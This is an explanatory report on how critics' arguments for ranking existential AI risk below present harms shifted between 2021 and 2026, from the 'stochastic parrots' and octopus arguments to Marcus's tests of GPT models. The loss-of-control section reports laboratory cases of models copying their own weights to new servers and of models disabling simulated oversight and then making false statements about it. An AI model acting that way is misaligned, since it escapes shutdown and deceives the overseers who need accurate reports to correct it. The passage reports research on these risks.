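# How the case for ranking existential AI risk below present harms changed between 2021 and 2026

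## Existential risk, present harms and what a priority claim needs

Existential AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Some leading computer scientists regard it as one of the most serious problems of the century. Others, often just as eminent, think it deserves less attention, money or legislation than present harms, a ranking called the priority conclusion in this report. Present harms are the damage that deployed AI systems already do through biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers.

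Between 2021 and 2026, critics continued to rank existential AI risk below present harms, but their most common reason changed. At first it was that language models repeat text without understanding it, then that newer models do not truly reason, and by 2025 that AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly and stay under human control. Whether this change matters depends on which premises the ranking needs, and people on both sides are often vague about that.

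### What the terms cover

The idea of existential risk comes from philosophy. Toby Ord defines it as the risk of human extinction or any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, while Nick Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) adopts Ord's definition because most of the AI debate is about people.

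Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two routes to existential catastrophe that dominate the discussion. The first is accident or misuse, such as a small group using an AI system to design and release a pathogen deadlier and more transmissible than anything in nature. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents, though a list of molecules is far from a weapon. The second route is a system whose goals conflict with human interests. In a scenario that goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove a hard theorem takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

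Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or correct. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by over 100 experts, reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For example, an agent might copy its own code to servers its operators do not know about and keep running after they shut down the original. An agent helping to run an electricity grid might switch off monitoring software that slows it down and give the engineers false reports. Researchers have produced small laboratory versions of both. One model copied what researchers had told it were its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements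 about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not yet do such things robustly in the real world, but their evidence stops in December 2025, so it does not cover the agents of 2026.

Other definitions of loss of control are looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as worded in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to be permanent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. So a loss of control is not always an existential catastrophe, and people could also cause an existential catastrophe by misusing AI that obeys them.

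It is easier to give concrete examples of present harms than of existential risk. Criminals use image generators to make fake nude photographs of real people and demand money to keep them private. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial face-analysis software in 2018 and found that it made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Bengio and colleagues call scams, blackmail and non-consensual imagery well documented, but they add that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

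The categories also overlap. Kasirzadeh argues that harms such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses could gradually weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that does not itself threaten humanity's future but raises the odds of a catastrophe or weakens the response to one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the term to AI that already exists. If that is right, some work on present harms also lowers existential risk, and the ranking hardly matters for that work.

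### The systems in dispute

Nearly all the systems in this debate are language models or contain one. A language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable weights. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software then calculates a penalty, which is larger when the network gave a lower probability to the token that actually followed. If "The capital of Kenya is" is followed by "Nairobi" and the network gave "Nairobi" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, about 1.6; at 0.9 it would be about 0.1. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats over an enormous body of text. The finished model writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text.

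Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can verify as correct. "It was trained to predict the next word" therefore fully describes how the earliest system below was trained, but only partly describes the training of the later ones.

- 2020: GPT-3, from the company OpenAI, a next-word predictor large enough to write fluent paragraphs on request.
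- November 2022: ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which brought the technology to the general public.
- 2023: GPT-4, a much stronger successor, and the model most people had in mind when extinction became front-page news.
- 2024: OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. Scores on mathematics tests jumped.
- 2026: AI agents, which combine a model with tools such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run code, and which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Just before that year began, according to Bengio and colleagues, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

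### Three claims that travel together

Skeptics make at least three different claims about existential AI risk, often together: that it is improbable, that it is less urgent than other problems, and that attention to it does damage. In an April 2024 interview with *El País*, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Santa Fe Institute professor Melanie Mitchell called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She said that putting all the focus there "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

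Refuting one of these three claims does not refute the others. Most people think a fire in their house is unlikely but still buy a smoke alarm. A risk can be likely but not urgent if it is decades away and nothing anyone does today would help. Talk of extinction could do damage even if the danger were real and close, for instance if companies used it to steer regulators away from the products they sell now.

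An exchange from May 2023 shows how easily the two sides can argue about different questions. More than 350 researchers and executives signed a sentence that called the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They were comparing it with other catastrophes, not with biased software. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, replied that the signatories were distracting people from data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem (Goudarzi 2023, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Bender answered their claim about priority with one about attention, and neither side had said how likely extinction was.

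Claims about attention need separate evidence, about money, headlines and legislative time. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability. Bengio and colleagues present this as a division of labour with a United Nations panel. A skeptic could fairly see it as an example of what Bender complained of, although one report's choice of topics is weak evidence either way.

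### The chain a catastrophe would need

Anyone who calls the risk improbable should be able to say where the story breaks. Four things have to happen. AI systems must become capable enough (C). They must have harmful goals, or people must put them to harmful use (H). Attempts at control must fail (F). And the damage must reach global scale (D). The probability of the whole chain is

P(C) × P(H given C) × P(F given C and H) × P(D given C, H and F).

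Each factor assumes that the earlier links have already come true, so the formula does not require the links to be independent.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked through a version of this while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (scientific research, hacking, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that model the world well enough to represent what gaining power would do for them. He then assigned a probability to each of six premises, which roughly correspond to the four links.

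| Link | Carlsmith's premises, for the years to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Such systems become possible and affordable to build (65%); there are strong incentives to build them (80%) | 52% |
| Harmful goals | Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (40%); some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%) | 26% |
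| Failure of control | The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| Global damage | The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises yields about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, close to Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the coming century. Both figures are judgments. When Carlsmith tried pessimistic and optimistic values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His total also leaves out the risk from misuse, which would have to be estimated from a separate chain of premises and added to his.

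Some people distrust the method of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Forecasters rarely give any step a very high probability, so each added step lowers the product, and they find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Carlsmith redid the calculation with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was by then used to thinking in six. This is a weak check, but the problem is as much a reason to doubt low estimates as to doubt the method.

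A skeptic can dispute any step in the estimate. Lowering the chance of building such systems by 2070 from 65% to 1%, with the other estimates unchanged, brings the total below 0.1%. Lowering only the chance that control fails, from 40% to 1%, brings it to a little over 0.1%. Skeptics who make these two changes agree almost exactly about the danger, but only the first relies on a capability premise, a claim that AI cannot do or will not soon do what a catastrophe requires. Only the first therefore has to revise the total substantially when the models improve.

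No step in the chain depends on whether the system understands what it is doing. A program that designs a working pathogen, for example, is dangerous whether or not it understands what a pathogen is. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behavior well, whatever goes on inside it. Bengio and colleagues likewise define the capabilities that matter for loss of control by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and make no assumption about consciousness.

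Whether a model understands can still matter as evidence of what it can do. If it only recombines familiar text, one would expect it to fail on problems unlike its training data and to lose track of long plans, which would be a reason to lower the capability factor. Goudarzi made a similar inference in 2023, when she wrote that language models often produce errors because they predict text from patterns, without knowledge. The argument therefore depends on predictions about what the systems will get wrong, which people can test.

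### The priority rule

Even an agreed probability would not settle what to do first. Carlsmith says outright that he does not compare work on AI risk with work on other issues. For that, the usual rule is to multiply three things for each problem and compare the results:

value of extra effort = probability × stakes × the share of the risk that the effort removes.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the first two factors with a medical chatbot. If it gives wrong advice in 1% of consultations and a liability claim costs $500,000 on average, the expected loss is $5,000 per consultation. The third factor determines whether a check on the chatbot is a priority. A check that halves the error rate is worth $2,500 per consultation, but even a very large expected loss is no reason to add a check that catches no errors.

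An example with invented numbers applies the rule to two very different problems. Suppose $100 million could either remove one ten-thousandth of the risk of extinction from AI or make hospital software safer, which would certainly save 1,000 lives. With 8 billion people alive, the first option would save 8,000 lives in expectation if the risk of extinction is 1%, and 800 if it is 0.1%. The two options would save the same number at a risk of 0.125%, so on these numbers a person could think extinction from AI very unlikely and still be wrong to put the hospital software first.

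But the share of the risk that the money would remove, one ten-thousandth, is the least certain figure in the calculation. If the money removed only a millionth of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 12.5%, and a skeptic who fully accepted Ord's one-in-ten estimate could still fund the hospital. Counting future generations among the stakes would lower the break-even probability considerably. Some critics also reject the use of a common unit, arguing that an injustice to identifiable people can't be measured on the same scale as extinction.

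### Who the skeptics are

The people who defend the priority conclusion do not form a school. They come to it from different work and want different things.

Linguists and AI ethicists such as Bender and Gebru want companies to answer for what their products do to people now. Their case rests partly on doubts about whether models understand language, but much of it concerns power: who profits, whose data and labor the systems use, and who gets to frame the discussion.

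Cognitive scientists study what minds do and ask whether machines do it too. They include Mitchell, who works on abstraction and analogy, and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Their best-known doubts are about machine intelligence, but Pinker also makes an argument about control that would hold even if machines became very intelligent. His answer to the idea of a tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is that people should simply not build one.

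Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are Princeton computer scientists whose main concern is policy. They hold that institutions can keep AI under control, and they rely on a premise about diffusion, that AI's effects come slowly because people and organizations take time to adopt it, however capable the models are. Both have also taken part in the safety debate through the *International AI Safety Report*, Kapoor as a member of its writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

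Some AI researchers think language models are a dead end and want the field to build something else. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is the most prominent, and François Chollet, who designed a puzzle test meant to defeat memorization, has argued along similar lines. Their doubt is about one kind of machine, so by itself it is a reason to expect the danger later, not to rule it out. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the two men's assessments of the risk differ so wildly that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

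## 2020–2022: the claim that language models repeat text without understanding

The linguists' doubts came first and began as a dispute about research methods. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) objected to computer scientists' claims that models such as BERT and GPT-2 (GPT-3's predecessor) understand language. They argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They were writing about the direction of the field and made no claim about danger.

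### The octopus test

The argument starts from two definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language, which Bender and Koller write as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to achieve. When someone in a stuffy room calls out "Open the window!", the expression is those three words and the intent is to get the listener to open that particular window. Understanding means working out the intent from the expression. To do this, a listener needs to know the conventional meaning of the words, know the situation, and guess what the speaker wants.

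In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer each message. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

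In Bender and Koller's 2020 thought experiment, an octopus called O listens to messages between two people, A and B, then starts answering A in B's place. Its small talk is convincing, because such messages mostly serve a social purpose and only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions and asks how it worked. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote when A mentioned ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has nothing useful to send, and the bear eats her. When Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

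O is assumed to be extremely intelligent, so what it lacks must be the right kind of data. Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but with no compiler and no examples of what any program does when it runs. They argue that asking this model to execute a program would be unfair, because nothing in its training data connects the code to its effects, and more code would not change that. More telegrams would not help O either, because people constantly have new things to communicate and O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

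The step about memorizing is the weakest part of the argument. A system that found a compact rule for producing good replies would not need an infinite list, and how much of the world such a rule can capture from text alone is a question for experiment. Colleagues also pointed out that real Java code includes unit tests, short programs that specify which output a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner that could identify and interpret these tests would have partial access to meaning.

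In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller limited their claim that language models cannot learn meaning to systems trained only on predicting text. They thought photographs paired with captions, or dialogues marked for whether they succeeded, could teach a system some meaning. The argument therefore covers GPT-3 completely but ChatGPT less clearly, because OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers.

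### What the Stochastic Parrots paper warned about

The phrase "stochastic parrots", which made the argument famous, came a year later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The paper, by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"), asked whether language models can be too big. Gebru led Google's work on AI ethics and lost her job over the paper, according to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026).

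They define a stochastic parrot as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data. It does so according to probabilities of how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". The text seems coherent because readers automatically imagine an author with beliefs and intentions. Most of the harms in the paper follow either from that illusion or from the sheer size of the models:

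- Energy and money. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one training project emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. (David Patterson and colleagues at Google later recalculated it as about 3 tonnes.) People in the Maldives suffer from the warming, while nobody builds comparable models in their language, Dhivehi.
- Training data too large to inspect. OpenAI collected GPT-2's text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men. A fixed collection of text also preserves old attitudes after society has moved on.
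- Misdirected research. Scientists spend their time beating tests of language understanding with ever larger models and may learn nothing about understanding.
- Biased and abusive output. Readers absorb stereotypes and slurs from fluent text, some act on them, and the text ends up in the training data of later models. Software that sorts people or documents can carry the same biases into decisions, where nobody sees them.
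- Deliberate misuse. GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, so extremists could fill a message board with imaginary sympathizers, recruit real ones and cause violence.
- Fluent mistranslation. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" on Facebook as "attack them".
- Leaked personal data. A user can prompt a large model into reproducing private details from its training text.

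The paper does not discuss extinction, existential risk or loss of control. The closest it comes is in the conclusion, where Bender and colleagues warn that applications built to mimic humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms". They call such work a bright line in ethical AI development, and the harms they mean are to society and to particular social groups. They neither deny that AI could cause a catastrophe nor rank present harms above that risk. The four authors first addressed the subject together in March 2023, in a statement on the letter calling for a pause in AI development.

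None of the harms in the list requires a model to understand anything, and some are worse because it doesn't. For example, a man was arrested after a machine mistranslated "good morning", an error that an accountable translator who understood the phrase would not have made.

### From "no understanding" to "no threat"

Other people drew the conclusion about extinction, including the historian Thomas Haigh in the *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* column of Communications of the ACM. Haigh explains that language models choose one plausible word after another, cites the parrot phrase, and reports that ChatGPT gave wrong advice on all six of his altered versions of a famous probability puzzle. He treats the 2023 statement on extinction as a kind of advertising. A warning that large language models will kill everyone, he writes, would prompt awkward questions such as "how, exactly?"

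Few people write out the whole argument, but it seems to need these steps:

1. Language models train only on form, so they have no access to meaning.
2. A system with no access to meaning understands nothing.
3. A system that understands nothing has no goals and no general competence.
4. A system with no goals and no general competence poses no existential threat.

Bender and Koller make a serious case, with the qualifications above, that a pure text predictor such as GPT-3 has no access to meaning. It then follows almost by definition that such a model lacks understanding, since they define understanding as getting from an expression to the intent behind it. Their argument runs into problems when it is extended to goals and competence.

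A chess engine beats every living human player without knowing what a king is or that it has an opponent. Haigh himself notes that programmers mastered chess with techniques that had little plausible connection to human cognition. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists chess programs alongside translation and photo-matching software as unrelated technologies that share a marketing label. Both remarks are fair, and both make it harder to argue that a system must understand in order to steer towards an outcome against determined opposition. Anyone who plays the engine does best to assume that it is trying to win, and Carlsmith's definition of a planner requires no more than that.

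The chess engine lacks generality. A skeptic could therefore give up the claim about goals and keep the one about competence, that a system without understanding may master a closed game but will never cope with the variety of situations that taking power would involve. This is a much better argument, but it is a prediction about behavior, which a definition of meaning can't establish. Even in 2021, language models were less narrow than chess engines. Bender and colleagues observed that developers could adapt one model to summarizing or answering questions with very few examples, though they described these tasks as only "apparently" involving meaning.

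A program can do harm on a large scale without understanding anything, so incompetence does not guarantee safety. A computer worm, for example, copies itself from machine to machine through a security flaw and can do only what its author wrote into it. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

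WannaCry was still nowhere near an existential threat, partly because it could not respond to countermeasures. The worm tried to contact a particular web address before spreading, and a security researcher stopped most copies by registering that address. A system that found a new flaw after every countermeasure would have been far harder to stop. That would take flexible competence, and the argument needed to show that flexible competence requires understanding.

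The argument therefore assumes, without saying so, that harm on the largest scale requires understanding. The harms in the Stochastic Parrots paper do not support this assumption, and neither does the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. The octopus, O, wants company, cuts a cable and deceives A for as long as she lives, all without knowing what any English word means. Bender and Koller gave O a mind to make a point about learning, so the story is not evidence about real models, but it does treat having goals and knowing what words mean as separate things.

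I suspect the argument persuades people mainly because "understanding" has two senses.

Bender and Koller use "understanding" to mean a link between words and what people mean by them. In the everyday sense, understanding is a practical ability, so a mechanic who understands engines can repair them. The facts about how language models are trained bear on the first sense, but the argument's conclusion about safety depends on the second. The argument also leaves out that people can use a system with no goals of its own to cause harm.

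### Internal models in networks trained on sequences

Bender and colleagues also wrote that the text a language model generates is not grounded in "any model of the world". Researchers can check this claim by looking inside a network. In late 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations*, tested a similar idea on Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games. The model received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict the next move.

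Othello-GPT proposed an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions. Li and colleagues had kept a quarter of the possible openings out of its training, and it did almost as well on games that began with them, so it had not simply memorized games. The researchers then trained a probe, a small second network that predicts what is on each square from the first network's internal activity. The best probes were right about 98% of the time.

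A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To rule this out, the researchers changed the model's internal activity so that the probe would read a different board, for example with one disc flipped. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. A system trained only on sequences can therefore develop an internal model of whatever generated them and use it to make predictions.

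Othello is a favorable test case, though, because the list of moves fixes the position of every disc, whereas text leaves out most of what is true of the world. Later work also found internal models that were less complete than good predictions would suggest. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths accurately. When they trained it further to output the force on each planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best fitted them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

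In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked one of the company's commercial Claude models to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found activity representing Texas inside the model before it answered "Austin". When they replaced this with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This looks like a step of inference rather than the retrieval of a stock phrase. But their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model's training had also gone beyond text prediction, so the result is weak evidence about what a model can learn from the form of language alone.

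*The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence*, a column in The Irish Times, uses Anthropic's interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, to dismiss the claim that language models merely parrot text as "incurious scepticism". The columnist complains that skeptics never properly defined words such as "understanding", which is unfair to Bender and Koller, who defined it with unusual care. The columnist also notes that the Anthropic researchers do not claim that the models "really" think.

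### Bender's answer and *The AI Con*

Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that networks form internal models. They accept that the activity inside a network captures some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but call this a weak reflection of meaning itself. It doesn't link words to objects or intents, and it would not be enough to build the coconut catapult in their thought experiment. On this view, Othello-GPT has found structure in lists of moves without learning what any move means.

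Bender and Koller considered what would follow if a translation program trained only on separate texts in two languages became as accurate as one trained on paired translations. They wrote that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. One can say the same of any task a model masters. This reply is consistent, and it allows the premise that models understand nothing to be kept whatever they achieve. But with each success the premise rules out less of what models might do, which makes it less useful in arguments about danger.

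Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, research director of an institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google, brought the case to general readers in *The AI Con* (2025). According to El País, they argue over more than 300 pages that AI is not really intelligent, makes more mistakes than its sellers admit, and depends on the remote work of thousands of people, and that there is no reason to expect it to cause an apocalypse. The excerpts Bender lists in *Media* deal with hidden labor, government officials who hand their work to chatbots, and the idea of machines with general intelligence.

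Most of this concerns who profits from AI and who is harmed by it. A system can be unintelligent, unreliable and dependent on hidden labor and still do enormous damage, so the book's other claims don't establish the one about the apocalypse. Bender's more direct argument is about motive. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said that prophets of doom and of utopia tell the same story, that all-powerful machines are here or nearly here, and that this story helps sell the product. That is a good reason to discount what AI companies say about their products, but it isn't evidence about what the products can do, and it fits poorly with warnings from academics who have nothing to sell.

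Bender's premise has not changed since 2021. The outline of a talk by Bender (2023), *ChatGP-why*, includes the heading "Form vs. meaning: Why language models don't 'understand'", and in 2026 she told El País that the models only manipulate form, although developers now train them on much more than text prediction. But she now gives test results less weight as evidence against that premise. In 2020, Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, as the octopus O does in their thought experiment when asked for help against a bear. By January 2026, Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, held that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent.

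## Tests set by skeptics since 2019, and how later models did

Bender now gives test results little weight, but other skeptics based their arguments on them. They asked models questions that most children can answer, published the silly replies and drew conclusions about the technology. Several people then put the same questions to the next model.

One model's wrong answer is no guide to how next year's model will do unless something in the design rules out success. Skeptics often went from "GPT-3 gets this wrong" to "language models can't do this" without arguing separately for the broader claim. Arguments about existential AI risk need a claim of that broader kind, because their premise about capabilities is a forecast.

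### Pronouns in a suitcase

One of the tests dates from 2011, before large language models, when the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with short questions about pronouns. He then developed the questions with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, and they called them Winograd schemas, after the AI researcher Terry Winograd. In one example, a program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and must say what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. The two sentences differ by only one word, so the designers thought that statistics about which words go together would be little help, and that a program would have to know something about objects and containers.

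Winograd questions ask which of two things a pronoun refers to. In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58% of them right, not far above guessing. By 2019, language models with some extra training on similar questions had passed 90%. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI then collected about 44,000 new questions, called WinoGrande, and used an algorithm to remove those that could be answered from word associations. The best model scored 79% on the new questions, while people scored 94%. In 2023, OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4.

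Davis and Morgenstern later wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Marcus and others. They accepted that models had passed the test but denied that this showed common sense. Their position was candid, but it also meant the designers had misjudged what their test required.

### Marcus's prompts to GPT-2 and GPT-3

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has set more of these tests than anyone else. In January 2020, he published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, which showed how GPT-2 completed sentences he had started. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It correctly gave Greek as the language of a person from Athens, but gave "fluent Creole" for a person from Mykonos.

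Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment testing John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns from experience. GPT-2 had learned from the text of 8 million websites, with no built-in grammar or notion of objects, time or cause. Marcus concluded that the experiment had "so far" failed and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. "So far" limits his conclusion to GPT-2, but the advice about investment makes sense only if larger models of the same kind would fail too.

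GPT-3 came out a few months later, with about a hundred times as many adjustable weights as GPT-2. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, tested it on six new kinds of problem. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer whose suit is stained owns a clean and stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3's continuation had him wear it to court. Marcus and Davis wrote that the system learns "correlations between words, and nothing more" and that the extra data had helped only a bit.

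They also found that GPT-3 answered the juice question correctly when it was longer and multiple-choice, but they objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a strong argument against trusting GPT-3 with medical advice, but a weaker one about what it can do. If some wording brings out the right answer, the model probably contains the information needed to produce it.

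OpenAI had refused Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran about 150 prompts for them. Their notes said that the prompts were not a representative sample. They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled sensibly. That is a reasonable way to find out whether failures exist, but it can't show how common they are.

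### The 2022 dispute over larger models

In June 2022 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander put the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. By his scoring in *My Bet* (Alexander 2022), it passed between five and seven of the nine prompts he took from the GPT-2 article and four and a half of the six from Marcus and Davis. It gave the total number of trophies as three, and in its continuation the juice drinker took a cautious sip and lived. It still had the lawyer wear the bathing suit, but added that this was not normal court attire and suggested excuses to offer the judge. Alexander thought this was part of a cycle in which Marcus finds a trivial task that a model fails, a bigger model passes it, and the skeptics find another task.

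Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, replied that he and Davis had never based their case on particular sentences. He agreed that models were now more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change" because he thought they still had no internal model of the world and only matched patterns in a larger body of text. He wrote that large language models on their own are inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world and need to be combined with symbolic systems, which are programs that apply explicit rules to explicit facts. His claim was about large language models as a kind, and it could support a forecast.

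Davis found that Alexander's method was flawed because it retested only the questions the old version got wrong. GPT-3 picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question well on one try and badly on the next. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, about half of its failures will come out right when they are asked again, even if the model hasn't changed. When Davis reran the full set of questions from the 2020 article, he found a much smaller improvement, and the new version did worse on some questions.

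Marcus then offered a bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander turned it down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he expected Marcus to win. Both men thought GPT-4 would make silly mistakes, so finding some could not settle their disagreement, which was about whether the mistakes would keep getting rarer until models matched people.

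Alexander's case was that nobody could know from two data points where the improvement would stop. GPT-2 had about 1 billion weights and GPT-3 about 100 billion, while the brain, on an estimate he himself called irresponsible, has the equivalent of 100 trillion. He also asked a five-year-old the Marcus questions. She got 73% and GPT-3 got 63%, and he wondered whether Marcus would say that she lacked a world model. He called himself close to 50-50 on whether scale alone would produce that ability, and he committed to some probabilities for the years before 2030:

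- 97% that a language model will appear that is significantly better by Marcus's own admission.
- 66% that one will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for instance by beating a ten-year-old on questions like these.

He gave only a 40% chance to the strongest version of his view, that the first widely accepted artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as flexible as a person) will need no new paradigm.

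He added that a GPT that killed everyone by matching patterns from the lives of Caesar and Alexander the Great would be just as deadly even if it lacked true intelligence.

Pinker joined in with *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a post on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who was about to spend a year working on safety at OpenAI. Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before, because he thought huge training sets at best make up for the lack of a world model. He did not think critics who kept finding new blunders were moving the goalposts. He saw Marcus and Davis as scientists testing whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, and he thought scientists should devise sharper tests as they learn more.

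That defends the tests better as psychology than as forecasts, because a critic who can always replace a passed test with a harder one never has to say which result would prove him wrong.

Pinker added that even a model free of such blunders would not be approaching general intelligence, because he thinks the idea is meaningless. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so on his view there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He concluded that there would be no omnipotent superintelligence and no existential threat, "just better and better gadgets". The dangers he took seriously were mass unemployment, systems that sort people unfairly, and systems built to deceive, so his position was very close to the priority conclusion.

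Aaronson answered by imagining a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. He argued that anyone would call a society of such simulations superintelligent, so whether people can build one is an engineering question. Pinker replied that Einstein was no genius about world affairs, and that scientists who think a thousand times faster would not speed up science a thousandfold, because their experiments would take just as long. He is probably right about experiments, which is a reason to expect slower progress in physics and medicine. But an attacker can break into computer networks without running slow physical experiments.

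Later models did not repeat the blunders. In 2022, Aaronson noticed that Marcus and Alexander differed much less in their stated probabilities than in their rhetoric.

### GPT-4 and the charge of leaked answers

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a forum user reported in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* that the model had answered all fifteen questions in Alexander's post correctly. Luck on a second try can't explain this, because a model with an even chance on each question would get all fifteen right about once in 33,000 attempts.

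Leaked answers might explain the improvement. By 2023 the questions were widely available online, and OpenAI did not disclose what it had trained GPT-4 on. Marcus had already suggested in 2022 that someone might have added his examples to the training data. Others had similar suspicions about GPT-3. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a user retrying a question about a meaningless correlation involving Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier added fanciful details about corn, krill and North Korean cell phones. Now it gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation.

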